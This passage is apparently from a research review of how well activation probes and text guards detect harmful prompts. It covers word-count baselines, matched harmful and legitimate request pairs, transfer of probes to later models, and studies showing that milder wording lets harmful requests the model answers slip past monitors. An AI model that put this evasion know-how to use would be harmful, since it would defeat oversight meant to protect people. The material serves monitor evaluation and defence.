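For the second test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent and kept the grammar and length. A request for instructions on making a weapon might become a request for instructions on making bread. Probes trained on the original harmful prompts correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. The remaining phrasing was enough to trigger the probes, so they cannot be responding only to harmful meaning. They also cannot be simple keyword detectors, because most of the harmful keywords were gone. However, some of the replacements may have been strange, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose words that sounded or looked like the originals.

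The third test checked whether the phrasing was responsible for the false alarms. GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts but kept their innocent content, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The innocent topics therefore cannot have caused the false alarms. But the paper describes no matching test in which GPT-4o rewords the harmful prompts. If the probes classified almost anything in GPT-4o's style as harmless, they would get the same high score but miss harmful prompts in that style.

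The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which suggests that they respond to alarming words as well as to phrasing. Llorente-Saguer's high AUROC on the same safe prompts is compatible with this, because a probe can rank harmful prompts above safe ones and still flag many safe ones if its threshold is badly placed.

The choice of layer or classifier did not explain the failures. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all lost more than 50 points on AdvBench, and logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on cleaned prompts. However, when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. So the information that the probes lacked was available to the models, at least when they were asked directly.

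A probe may detect harmful intent better if the model is first asked to classify the message. *Prompted to Discriminate* adds a 29-token classification instruction after the user's message and trains the probe on the activation at the end of the instruction. This consistently improved detection. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the instruction's format, since an instruction with meaningless criteria improved ranking just as much. Naming the real classes, malicious and benign, helped the probe catch more malicious prompts at a low false-positive rate.

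*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the probes still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but in reverse, ranking nearly every harmful prompt below nearly every harmless one. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words, but only weak evidence that the activations contained no other useful information.

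### High scores before training

An untrained model cannot represent harm, so if a probe succeeds on its activations, that success must come from the text. In an exploratory blog post, Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They used seven categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, with up to 1,000 harmful training prompts in each and Alpaca prompts as the harmless group. At each checkpoint they computed the directions as differences of means at layer 15. The AUROC was already about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialisation, although they had expected it to rise during training.

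The reason is that even random numbers can identify words. Before training, each token *w* in the vocabulary has its own random vector *e*(*w*). Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Suppose, as a simplification, that the untrained layers just average the vectors of the *n* tokens in a prompt, and that every vector has length 1:

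*h* = (1/*n*) · [*e*(*w*₁) + … + *e*(*w*ₙ)]

Let *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) be the frequency of token *w* in the harmful and the harmless training prompts. The difference of means is then the sum of (*p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)) · *e*(*w*) over the vocabulary. Because different tokens have nearly perpendicular vectors, almost all the cross terms in the dot product vanish, which leaves

*v*·*h* ≈ (1/*n*) · [(*p*(*w*₁) − *q*(*w*₁)) + … + (*p*(*w*ₙ) − *q*(*w*ₙ))].

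The probe's score adds up how much more common each token of the prompt is in harmful training prompts than in harmless ones, so the probe is a word-count classifier. A real untrained network also passes the vectors through random matrices, but these mostly keep the vectors for different words distinct.

Earlier research on untrained networks is consistent with this explanation. *No Training Required* (2019) found that random sentence encoders rivalled trained ones on tasks that depend on spotting certain words. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that probes on randomly initialised models were only as accurate as probes on the models' unprocessed word vectors. Untrained models do not always rival trained ones. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), features from three untrained models had average scores of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, against 0.76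 to 0.84 for the trained versions. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) concludes that accuracy alone does not reveal what a representation encodes, and proposes measuring how compactly a probe can transmit the labels, which separates trained from untrained models more clearly.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the harmful and harmless test prompts in different vocabulary, without changing the directions. AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then improved unevenly during training and was high again by the final checkpoints. So the high early scores depended largely on shared words, but training added something that didn't depend on them.

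They also tested the directions on Wang and colleagues' prompts. With the cleaned prompts as the harmless set, the AUROC was close to chance in the untrained model and rose during training. The trained model can therefore rank harmful prompts above cleaned ones, even though Wang and colleagues' probes flagged most of both. Harmful and cleaned prompts still differ in a few words, so part of the rise may come from the trained model placing related words close together. With the reworded prompts as the harmless set, high AUROCs reappeared early in training. Rewording only the harmless prompts had evidently created a new difference in style, which supports the objection to Wang and colleagues' third test.

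### Prompts that share their alarming words

A fairer test uses harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where most types of safe prompt have unsafe counterparts with similar vocabulary. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, kept each safe type together with its counterparts, and tested each probe on a group it had not seen. A probe therefore could not succeed by learning that one particular verb is dangerous.

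The text-only classifiers used the same training and test prompts. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.508, single words 0.679 and adjacent word pairs 0.680. The best text-only classifier counted sequences of three to five characters and reached 0.728. Tsatsos then trained on all of XSTest and tested on OR-Bench, using its harmful-sounding but benign prompts as the safe group and its toxic prompts as the unsafe group. Some tests added 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions to the safe group.

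| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text classifier in all eight groups, with an average lead of 0.15 to 0.20. This is good evidence that probes don't only count words. Both kinds of classifier did worse on the new prompts in OR-Bench, but the probes' scores fell more, which reduced their lead to between 0.03 and 0.20. For Llama, the uncertainty ranges of the probe and the text classifier overlapped.

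At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts that sounded harmful. Labeling mistakes explain few of these false positives if the benchmark's own estimate of under 2% is roughly right. The probes apparently respond to how harmful a prompt sounds as well as to whether it is harmful. A threshold chosen on XSTest to catch 90% of its unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

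### Reusing a probe on a later model

Tsatsos mainly wanted to find out whether a probe still works after further training of the model. For each of the four base models, Tsatsos applied the probe unchanged to the developer's chat version and to a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on reasoning written by its stronger model, R1.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench the change was between −0.015 and +0.053. A simple model shows why a rotation of this size need not do much damage. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves of equal width, with their centres *d* widths apart, then

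AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a space where the prompts spread equally in all directions, a rotation by angle θ reduces *d* to *d* · cos θ. For a successor whose own probe has an AUROC of 0.92, a rotation of 30° would lower the transferred probe's AUROC to about 0.89. The real probes did better than this model predicts. On the distilled models they kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with a prediction of 82% to 86%. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

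The rotation was also not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts.

Reusing a probe on a model's successors saves an auditor from collecting labels and training a new probe for every release. But successful transfer is weak evidence that the probe measures harm, because a successor has to represent the same words as its base model, so a probe that only detects vocabulary could transfer just as well. The original probe's weaknesses may also transfer. On the distilled models, the reused probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's benign prompts that sounded harmful.

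### Misleading words in a harmless task

The strongest evidence that probes can predict correctly despite misleading words comes from a study unrelated to harm. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities an AI agent needs to answer a query. Each query has three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. A prediction counts as jointly correct only if all three labels are right, so guessing would succeed one time in eight.

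The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 ordinary queries, then tested them on 220 queries whose wording suggests a wrong label. One query states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the agent must look up the current stock, but the answer is in the query.

| Classifier | Joint accuracy, ordinary queries | Joint accuracy, misleading queries |
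|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B probes | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

A bag of words counts words and ignores their order, though this one also counts adjacent pairs. The sentence embeddings are a tougher baseline because they come from another trained neural network, E5, but they did no better than word counts on the misleading queries. Probes on three other models had similar scores, between 58% and 62%. The misleading words still lowered the probes' scores by about 34 points. The probes' lead over the text-only classifiers was smallest on whether a query needs outside information, where Llama's probe was right on 73% of the relevant queries and the best text-only classifier on 65%.

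In both the misleading queries and domain substitution, the obvious interpretation of the words is wrong. But unlike a disguised request, each query states literally what the agent has to do. Choo and colleagues also kept only queries for which a second language model that had not seen the proposed labels confirmed that the labels were clear, so the hardest cases are probably missing. And a model could well represent the need for a calculator more robustly than it represents harm.

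Together with the XSTest comparison, this result shows that probes often detect more than vocabulary, though how much more depends on the test set. The probe's lead over the best text-only classifier grew from 8 to 22 points when Choo and colleagues made the wording misleading, but for three of Tsatsos's four models it shrank by more than a quarter between XSTest and OR-Bench. A probe's lead on one set of prompts is therefore a poor predictor of its lead on disguised requests. Even a probe that does no better than guessing could have a large lead on disguised requests. A word classifier trained on openly harmful prompts might rank these requests so far below alarming but harmless ones that its AUROC was 0.1, and a probe at the chance level of 0.5 would then lead by 0.4.

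## Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words but often differ in topic, as with killing time and killing a person. A stricter test keeps the topic the same and changes only what the writer asks for. For example, one request might ask how to sneak notes into an exam, and the other how an invigilator can spot them. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested harmfulness probes on 450 such pairs, though on more serious subjects.

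### How Schwarz built the pairs

Language models wrote candidate pairs to fixed criteria. The two requests in a pair had to share a topic and have a similar form but ask for different actions. Schwarz reviewed and labelled every candidate by hand. A request counted as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help cause harm; alarming vocabulary alone was not enough. It counted as harmless if it asked for legitimate work such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence.

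The pairs form four separate sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43. The set of 70 is the main one because Schwarz generated it separately and first reviewed it without seeing which request was meant to be harmful or how any probe had scored it. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote two candidates for each of the 70 pairs, and Schwarz accepted 132 of the 140 candidates. Each request has 20 to 38 words.

An automated judge that saw the requests one at a time agreed with 94.2% of the 900 labels. The labels seem sound, since removing the pairs where the judge disagreed with a label changed no AUROC by more than 0.023. When the judge saw whole pairs, it found that the two requests had the same topic in 92.9% of pairs but the same form in only 72.1%. The requests in a pair therefore sometimes differ in more than the action, and a probe could use those other differences to tell them apart.

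### A threshold carried over from other data

Schwarz tested abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three ordinary chat models, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 24B, and Qwen 2.5 32B.

The probe adapts Llorente-Saguer's difference of means with max-pooling. Schwarz fitted it to 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, then used another 100 of each to choose the layer. To catch about 95% of harmful requests, Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of the second 100 harmful requests. This method doesn't limit false positives.

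On the remaining 320 AdvBench requests and XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. Schwarz then applied each probe to the matched pairs, keeping its direction, layer and threshold the same. On the 70 main pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes caught 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones. Llama's probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests, so it was barely better than a detector that blocks everything. On the other three sets, the probes blocked between 46.5% and 100% of harmless requests.

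The same thresholds blocked few of XSTest's safe prompts. But many of those prompts use an alarming word without being about a dangerous topic, whereas the harmless requests in Schwarz's pairs are about the dangerous topic itself. So a low false-positive rate on XSTest doesn't show that a moderator or security analyst could get help with legitimate work.

### Ordering a pair and choosing a threshold

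Although the probes blocked most harmless requests, they gave the harmful request the higher score in 82.9% to 92.9% of the 70 pairs. Four invented scores show how a probe can order pairs well and still make a poor detector:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in an exam | 5 | 3 |
| Something more dangerous | 9 | 7 |

The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, so the ranking within pairs is perfect. But any threshold low enough to block the harmful request that scores 5 also blocks the harmless one that scores 7. AUROC also compares requests across pairs, and here it is 3/4 because that harmful request ranks below that harmless one.

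The invented scores follow a simple rule:

score = topic part + action part

The topic contributes 4 or 8 to a request's score, and the action adds 1 if it is harmful and subtracts 1 if it is not. Comparing a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic cancels the topic's contribution. But a detector in use receives one request at a time, so it cannot make this comparison.

Real scores also seem to depend partly on topic. Schwarz paired each harmful request with a new harmless one from the same broad category. For Llama, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 82.9% to an average of 71.2%. The original pairs also did clearly better than the new ones in three other models, while the difference was borderline in the largest Qwen model. The original partners therefore share something more specific than their category, which raises or lowers both scores together.

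A badly placed threshold could still account for some of the false positives, so Schwarz also refitted the threshold on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, without changing the probe. The measure was

balanced error = ½ · (share of harmful requests missed + share of harmless requests blocked).

Blocking everything gives a balanced error of 0.5, and the best possible threshold in the invented example gives 0.25. Llama's original threshold had a balanced error of at least 0.49, while the refitted thresholds gave 0.229 to 0.329. Refitting therefore helps considerably, but harmful and harmless scores still overlap a lot.

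Schwarz calls a case an "entanglement wall" if it meets several conditions fixed in advance. The probe must separate the broad data almost perfectly. On the matched pairs, its AUROC must drop by more than 0.10, but it must still order partners better than chance. It must also have a confirmed problem at its original threshold and a balanced error that stays above 0.20 after refitting. Three of the five probes met all the conditions, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and the other two gave mixed evidence.

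### Other classifiers and word counts

Schwarz also trained three other classifiers on the same activations: logistic regression, a support vector machine that can draw a curved boundary, and a small neural network. Two text-only baselines used the same training requests, one counting words and word pairs and the other counting sequences of three to five characters. All of them had thresholds set by the same rule. On the 70 main pairs they performed as follows, with ranges over the five models:

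| Classifier | AUROC | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.701–0.860 | 83–93% | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression | 0.799–0.893 | 94–97% | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.726–0.803 | 90–97% | 20–57% | 1–21% |
| Small neural network | 0.778–0.876 | 91–97% | 29–53% | 0–6% |
| Word counts | 0.54 | 59% | 73% | 66% |
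| Character sequences | 0.57 | 70% | 79% | 80% |

The three alternative probes instead blocked few harmless requests but missed at least a third of the harmful ones, although they had caught 92% to 97% of the unseen AdvBench requests at the same thresholds. Logistic regression was the best of the three, and with refitted thresholds its balanced error was 0.164 in three of the five models.

The text-only baselines had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data but were close to chance on the matched pairs, so activation probes are not the only classifiers that lose accuracy there. The difference-of-means probes scored 0.13 to 0.29 higher than the better baseline on the pairs, so they detect something about the requested action that word counts miss. However, this signal is too weak relative to the differences between topics to support a usable threshold.

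In three of the models, Schwarz also compared activations from the start of the model's reply with stored harmful and harmless examples. This method ranked requests better, with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.948, but at its fixed threshold it still blocked 46% to 74% of the harmless requests and 63% to 70% of XSTest's safe prompts.

### Training on matched labels

Classifiers trained on the pairs themselves did far better. Schwarz trained the three alternative classifiers on part of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest, without splitting any pair between training and testing. In the three smaller models, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and balanced error fell to between 0.036 and 0.114. Without further training, the same classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.972 to 0.982 on the set of 120 pairs and 0.930 to 0.973 on the set of 217.

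So the activations contain the distinction in a form that logistic regression can detect. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca doesn't learn it because topic alone separates those datasets almost perfectly. Matched pairs remove most of the advantage of relying on topic, as in the toy example. The same effect appears when selecting attention heads. Single heads chosen on the broad data had AUROCs of 0.511 to 0.910 on the pairs, while those chosen using the pairs' own labels had AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.984.

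Matched labels may not be necessary if the training data is varied enough. Schwarz fitted another probe to 3,008 hand-reviewed requests in 43 categories, none of them from the pairs, using whitening, which gives less weight to directions along which requests of the same class vary a lot. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages differ by (4, 2), and the variance within each class is 4 along the first number and 0.5 along the second. Dividing each difference by its variance gives (1, 4), so the second number now has more weight than the first. If topic varies widely within both classes, whitening reduces its influence.

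The whitened probes used a threshold set on separate requests from the same varied collection. They caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 16% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the 217 pairs, they caught 81% to 85% of the harmful requests and blocked 5% to 7% of the harmless ones. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Schwarz chose the method after seeing that it ranked the pairs well. But they suggest that much of the original failure came from narrow training data and a crude way of fitting the direction.

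An earlier version of Schwarz's paper reported weaker results on a different collection of 163 pairs. Classifiers trained on those pairs had AUROCs of 0.888 to 0.929 on unseen pairs, but only 0.661 to 0.780 when the test pairs came from a generation batch absent from the training data. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests, they blocked 80% to 100% of XSTest's safe prompts. The classifiers had evidently learned some patterns in how the language model wrote the pairs. The transfer between sets in the revised version is better evidence, although the pairs in all its sets are also machine-written and follow the same criteria.

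In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found a similar benefit for probes that detect prompt injections in an AI agent's tool results. The harmless examples in the usual training data come from other points in the attacked conversations. On such data, a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

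Adding two kinds of matched harmless example to the probes' training data reduced false positives. One kind was the same moment in a run without the attack, and the other was harmless text in the attack's formatting. For applications covered in training, the median false-positive rate across six models fell from 80% to 17% on the first kind and from 98% to 11% on the second. Each kind mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for, and probes trained with only the first still flagged 89% of the second. The new data also made the probes catch fewer plain-text attacks in unfamiliar applications, where they flagged 58% at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

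### When the model still knows and the probe does not

Wang and colleagues' probes missed harmful prompts that the models identified as harmful when asked directly. Schwarz tested for the same gap in Qwen 2.5 32B with 151 pairs of requests, both in their original form and after each of two mechanical changes to how the words were spelled out. Schwarz gave the model both requests in a pair and asked it to choose the more harmful one. The model chose correctly regardless of which request came first for 144 of the original pairs, and for 146 and 144 pairs after the two changes.

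The difference-of-means probe did much worse on the altered text. Its AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 and 0.721, and the share of harmful requests scoring above its threshold fell from 94.7% to 58.3% and 61.6%. Schwarz then looked only at pairs that the model judged correctly both before and after the change and whose harmful request originally scored above the threshold. After the change, 37.0% and 33.3% of those harmful requests no longer scored above it. A milder change to a few function words had almost no effect.

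Some of this loss arose because the probe covered only the first 64 tokens of each request, while the model received the full text. Both changes made every request longer than 64 tokens, and in 12 pairs the two altered requests received exactly the same score, presumably because they differed only after the cut-off. Choosing between two requests side by side is also easier than judging one alone.

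### What the text leaves open

Schwarz labelled the expressed request, meaning what the words ask for. A real decision about whether to help can depend on more than that:

*H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*)

The correct label for a request can depend on the writer's intent and context, such as their role and authorisation, as well as on the text. A probe on the prompt has access only to the text. If a security analyst and a burglar type the same question about a lock, the model computes the same activations for both, so any probe gives them the same score. If nine in ten people who send that question are legitimate, allowing it is wrong for one sender in ten and blocking it is wrong for nine in ten. No choice of layer or training data can bring the error rate on that question below one in ten.

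Anyone can claim to be authorised, and checking the claim requires information from outside the prompt, such as a verified account. In the pairs, a request counts as authorised only if it mentions authorisation, which avoids this difficulty but means that even a perfect score on them would not show that a probe can detect bad intentions.

Many requests also have no single correct label. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compares models' answers to benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, and treats limited help as the right response to the dual-use version. Some models changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase.

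A probe may fail to combine a request with the relevant context even when that context is in the prompt. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios. A harmless equivalent would be the rules "at most ten guests" and "at least ten guests", each combined with parties of five and fifteen. Each rule and each scenario appears once in a violation and once in a permitted case, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label.

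Difference-of-means probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54 AUROC, and separate guard models did no better. The best probe trained directly on these cases reached only 0.670, a much weaker recovery than Schwarz's. A language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one token, but 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. Schwarz's pairs state the harmful or legitimate action outright, whereas these cases require the model to work out how two statements bear on each other. The model may not do this in a single pass, which would leave little for a probe to detect.

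### The reverse of domain substitution

Domain substitution keeps the purpose and changes the apparent topic, the reverse of Schwarz's pairs. A probe that relies heavily on topic should therefore do poorly on both. In the invented example, the more dangerous harmful request scored 9, of which 8 came from its topic. If a disguise lowered the topic part to 2, the request would score 3, the same as the harmless question about exam notes.

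This prediction assumes that the topic part depends on the surface domain. If the model has inferred the target domain, the topic part might stay high. Schwarz's pairs cannot test this assumption because their harmful requests state their topic openly.

A probe trained on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic should lose less accuracy when the topic changes, since it has learned to rely on the requested action. But a disguised request describes even the action in the vocabulary of its benign subject, and the pairs contain no examples of this. Training on several wordings of one request might help, but Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest that the harmless examples would also have to match the disguise. The party messages, for example, should be paired with a real builder's message about a late crane, so that a probe could not tell them apart by their construction vocabulary.

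## The same harmful request in milder wording

Schwarz's pairs kept the topic and changed the action. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested 647 harmful requests, keeping the topic and action the same and changing only how openly the wording stated the aim, and recorded how the model and its detectors responded. This experiment is closer to domain substitution than matched pairs are, because the request stays harmful while its wording looks more innocent.

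### Three wordings of each request

Karne defines explicitness as how directly a prompt's wording states its aim, whatever that aim is. Each of the 647 requests has a blunt, a direct and a mild version. The originals come from three public benchmarks of harmful requests, and a language model wrote the other two versions of each. Only 14 of the originals were mild, so the model wrote nearly all the mild versions.

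The comparison is only meaningful if all three versions ask for the same thing. Two language model judges compared every new version with the original and rejected it if it added, dropped or changed a detail. They also rated explicitness from 1 to 10, and neighbouring versions had to differ by at least two points on average. The first attempt failed these checks for 242 requests. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused, so some of the most dangerous requests are missing.

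Two people then checked a sample of 100 requests. They judged that the three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases (one figure per person), and they picked the mild version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. So the distinction between the mild version and the other two is fairly reliable, but the distinction between direct and blunt is weak.

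### Is a milder request a different request?

Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, a chat model from Google, and counted the version as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the requested help. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the mild ones. Qwen3-32B answered more of each version (27, 114 and 482).

Karne tested whether a request in milder wording is a request for something milder, in which case the model is right to answer it. The test used the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording and answered in a milder one. Two automated graders compared each answer with the original request instead of the wording the model had seen. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two human annotators also judged whether answers delivered what was originally requested in usable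 form. One said yes for all 198 answers they rated, and the other for 194 of 200.

This answers the objection as far as the model's help is concerned, but it doesn't settle what a detector should do. An answer that helps someone with a harmful aim can also help people without one, and presumably more of those people send the mildly worded request. Karne's labels come from the original request, so some of the mild requests that detectors let through may be ones that most people would send for good reasons.

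### Recall on the requests the model answers

A monitor adds protection mainly on requests that the model would otherwise answer. Karne therefore measures recall, the share of harmful requests that a monitor flags, separately for the requests the model refuses and those it answers. Most evaluations don't do this. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, for example, counts every harmful prompt alike and reports an average F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) of up to 89.3 out of 100 over eight benchmarks.

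To make the monitors comparable, Karne set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 benign messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Karne kept each threshold the same for all three wordings.

Three of the monitors read Gemma's activations. Two are probes trained on 3,000 labelled prompts: a linear one that uses the last token of the request, and an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The third is a rebuilt Latent Guard, which compares a prompt with an average harmful and an average harmless one. On the mild requests they performed as follows:

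| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

Each monitor misses more than three quarters of the harmful requests that the model answers, even though its AUROC looks respectable, because at this threshold a request must score higher than 99% of benign messages to be flagged.

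Karne also tested four text guards, separate models that classify a request from its words alone. Their recall on the answered mild requests ranged from 4% for Llama Guard 3 to 55% for gpt-oss-safeguard, a 120-billion-parameter model that reasons about a written policy before classifying a request. Of the 344 requests whose wording changed Gemma's behaviour, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153. The internal monitors missed 259 to 270 despite their access to activations, though a probe takes far less compute to run than gpt-oss-safeguard.

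The requests the model answered differ from those it refused, so the gap could partly reflect severity. The model might answer requests about lesser harms, and the monitors might mainly flag requests about greater ones. Karne split the text guards' results into eight categories of harm, and the guards' pooled recall was higher on refused requests in every category, but severity can still vary within a category. Comparing different wordings of the same request avoids this problem. Latent Guard flagged 87% of the requests in blunt wording, 72% in direct wording and 44% in mild wording.

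With a looser threshold that flags 10% of benign messages instead of 1%, the linear probe misses 107 of the 344 requests instead of 270. Latent Guard improves less, from 261 misses to 170. So the probes rank many of these requests above most ordinary traffic, but not high enough to be caught at a threshold that a busy service could tolerate. The results also depend on which ordinary messages are used to set the threshold. When Karne set the 1% threshold on messages from a different collection, the ratio of the linear probe's recall on refused requests to its recall on answered ones rose from 3.2 to 8.1.

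Combining monitors hardly helped. If a pair flags a request whenever either member does, both members need stricter thresholds to keep the pair's false-positive rate at 1%. At that rate, no such pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and all seven monitors together missed 184 of the 344 requests. The stricter thresholds seem to account for more of this poor result than Karne's explanation, which is that the monitors share a blind spot. Their misses do overlap, but only modestly more than chance would predict. 250 requests got past both the attention probe and Latent Guard, compared with about 236 if their misses had been independent.

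### What happens to the model's own harm reading

To see why the internal monitors fail, Karne measured where each request lies along Gemma's harmfulness direction *v*, at the last token of the instruction. The unit is the standard deviation of the benign messages:

reading(*x*) = (*v*·*h*(*x*) − benign mean) / benign standard deviation.

An average benign message has a reading of 0. Latent Guard's threshold in this experiment is +2.1, which only 1% of benign messages exceed.

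| Wording | Average reading, answered requests | Average reading, refused requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Direct | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| Blunt | +1.5 | +4.9 |

In every wording, the answered requests are below the threshold on average and the refused ones are above it. Each row covers a different set of requests, so the nearly constant figures for answered requests don't show that wording has no effect on their readings. When Karne followed the same 344 requests from their blunt version to the mildest one that Gemma answered, their readings fell by 3.8 standard deviations on average, and the refusal reading, taken just before the reply, fell by 5.7.

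These figures also show how Latent Guard can have an AUROC of 0.83 and still catch only 24% of the answered requests. If the readings follow bell curves, with the averages in the first row and spreads that reproduce the two recall figures, the AUROC against benign messages would be about 0.78 for the answered requests and 0.89 for the refused ones. Weighting these by the 340 answered and 307 refused requests gives 0.83. The refused requests, which are easier to detect, raise the overall AUROC, though a detector matters less for them.

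The answered requests still carry some harm signal. On the same bell-curve assumption, a reading of +1.2 is higher than that of almost nine in ten benign messages, though this isn't enough to stand out from 10,000 ordinary messages. The remaining signal fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmful instructions tend to resemble other harmful ones at this token even when the model accepts them.

The drop in Gemma's harm reading is correlated with its answering, but Karne didn't steer Gemma to test whether the drop causes it to answer.

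### Steering a guard towards bluntness

Karne ran a steering experiment on one of the text guards, Qwen3Guard, to test whether explicitness alone could change its verdict. Qwen3Guard is itself a language model, with 8 billion parameters, and its internal harm reading also fell when the wording became milder.

Using half of the requests, Karne computed the average change in the guard's activations from the mild version to the blunt one. With *ê* for the direction of that change and *s* for its average size, the intervention on the other half was

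*h*′ = *h* + α · *s* · *ê*.

At α = 1, the activations move as far as they would on average if someone had replaced the mild wording with the blunt one. The text itself stays mild. Karne applied this at eight layers to the mild requests that Gemma answers, and compared it with three other directions of the same length:

| Direction added | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
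| Explicitness | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness without its harm component | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness from harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

Each percentage is the share of requests that the guard flags. The random direction does almost nothing, so the effect does not come from disturbing the activations in general.

For the second row, Karne removed the part of the explicitness direction that lies along the guard's harm direction. Pushing along the remainder hardly moved the guard's harm reading, but at half strength it produced about half of the original increase, and at full strength the guard flagged 85%. These results somewhat overstate how much of the original effect came from outside the harm direction, because Karne scaled the remainder back up to full length. If the explicitness direction were (0.6, 0.8) and the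 harm direction (1, 0), removing the harm component would leave (0, 0.8), and rescaling would give (0, 1), a stronger push along the second axis than in the original.

What remains may be explicitness or, as Karne acknowledges, information about harm that a difference of means doesn't capture. But the direction in the third row, which Karne computed from 450 ordinary harmless prompts, each in three wordings, still raised the share flagged to 96%. It also raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, slightly more than the direction from harmful requests did. Much of what the harm direction measures therefore seems to be how bluntly a prompt is worded.

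But bluntness alone can't be enough for the guard to flag a prompt. Before any retraining, it flagged only 1.4% of 2,000 other harmless prompts in their original wording, even though many of them presumably say plainly what they want. Perhaps the guard flags a prompt only when it has both some sign of a harmful subject and a blunt enough tone. Karne steered only harmful requests, so we don't know whether the same steering would make the guard flag a harmless one.

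### Training on several wordings

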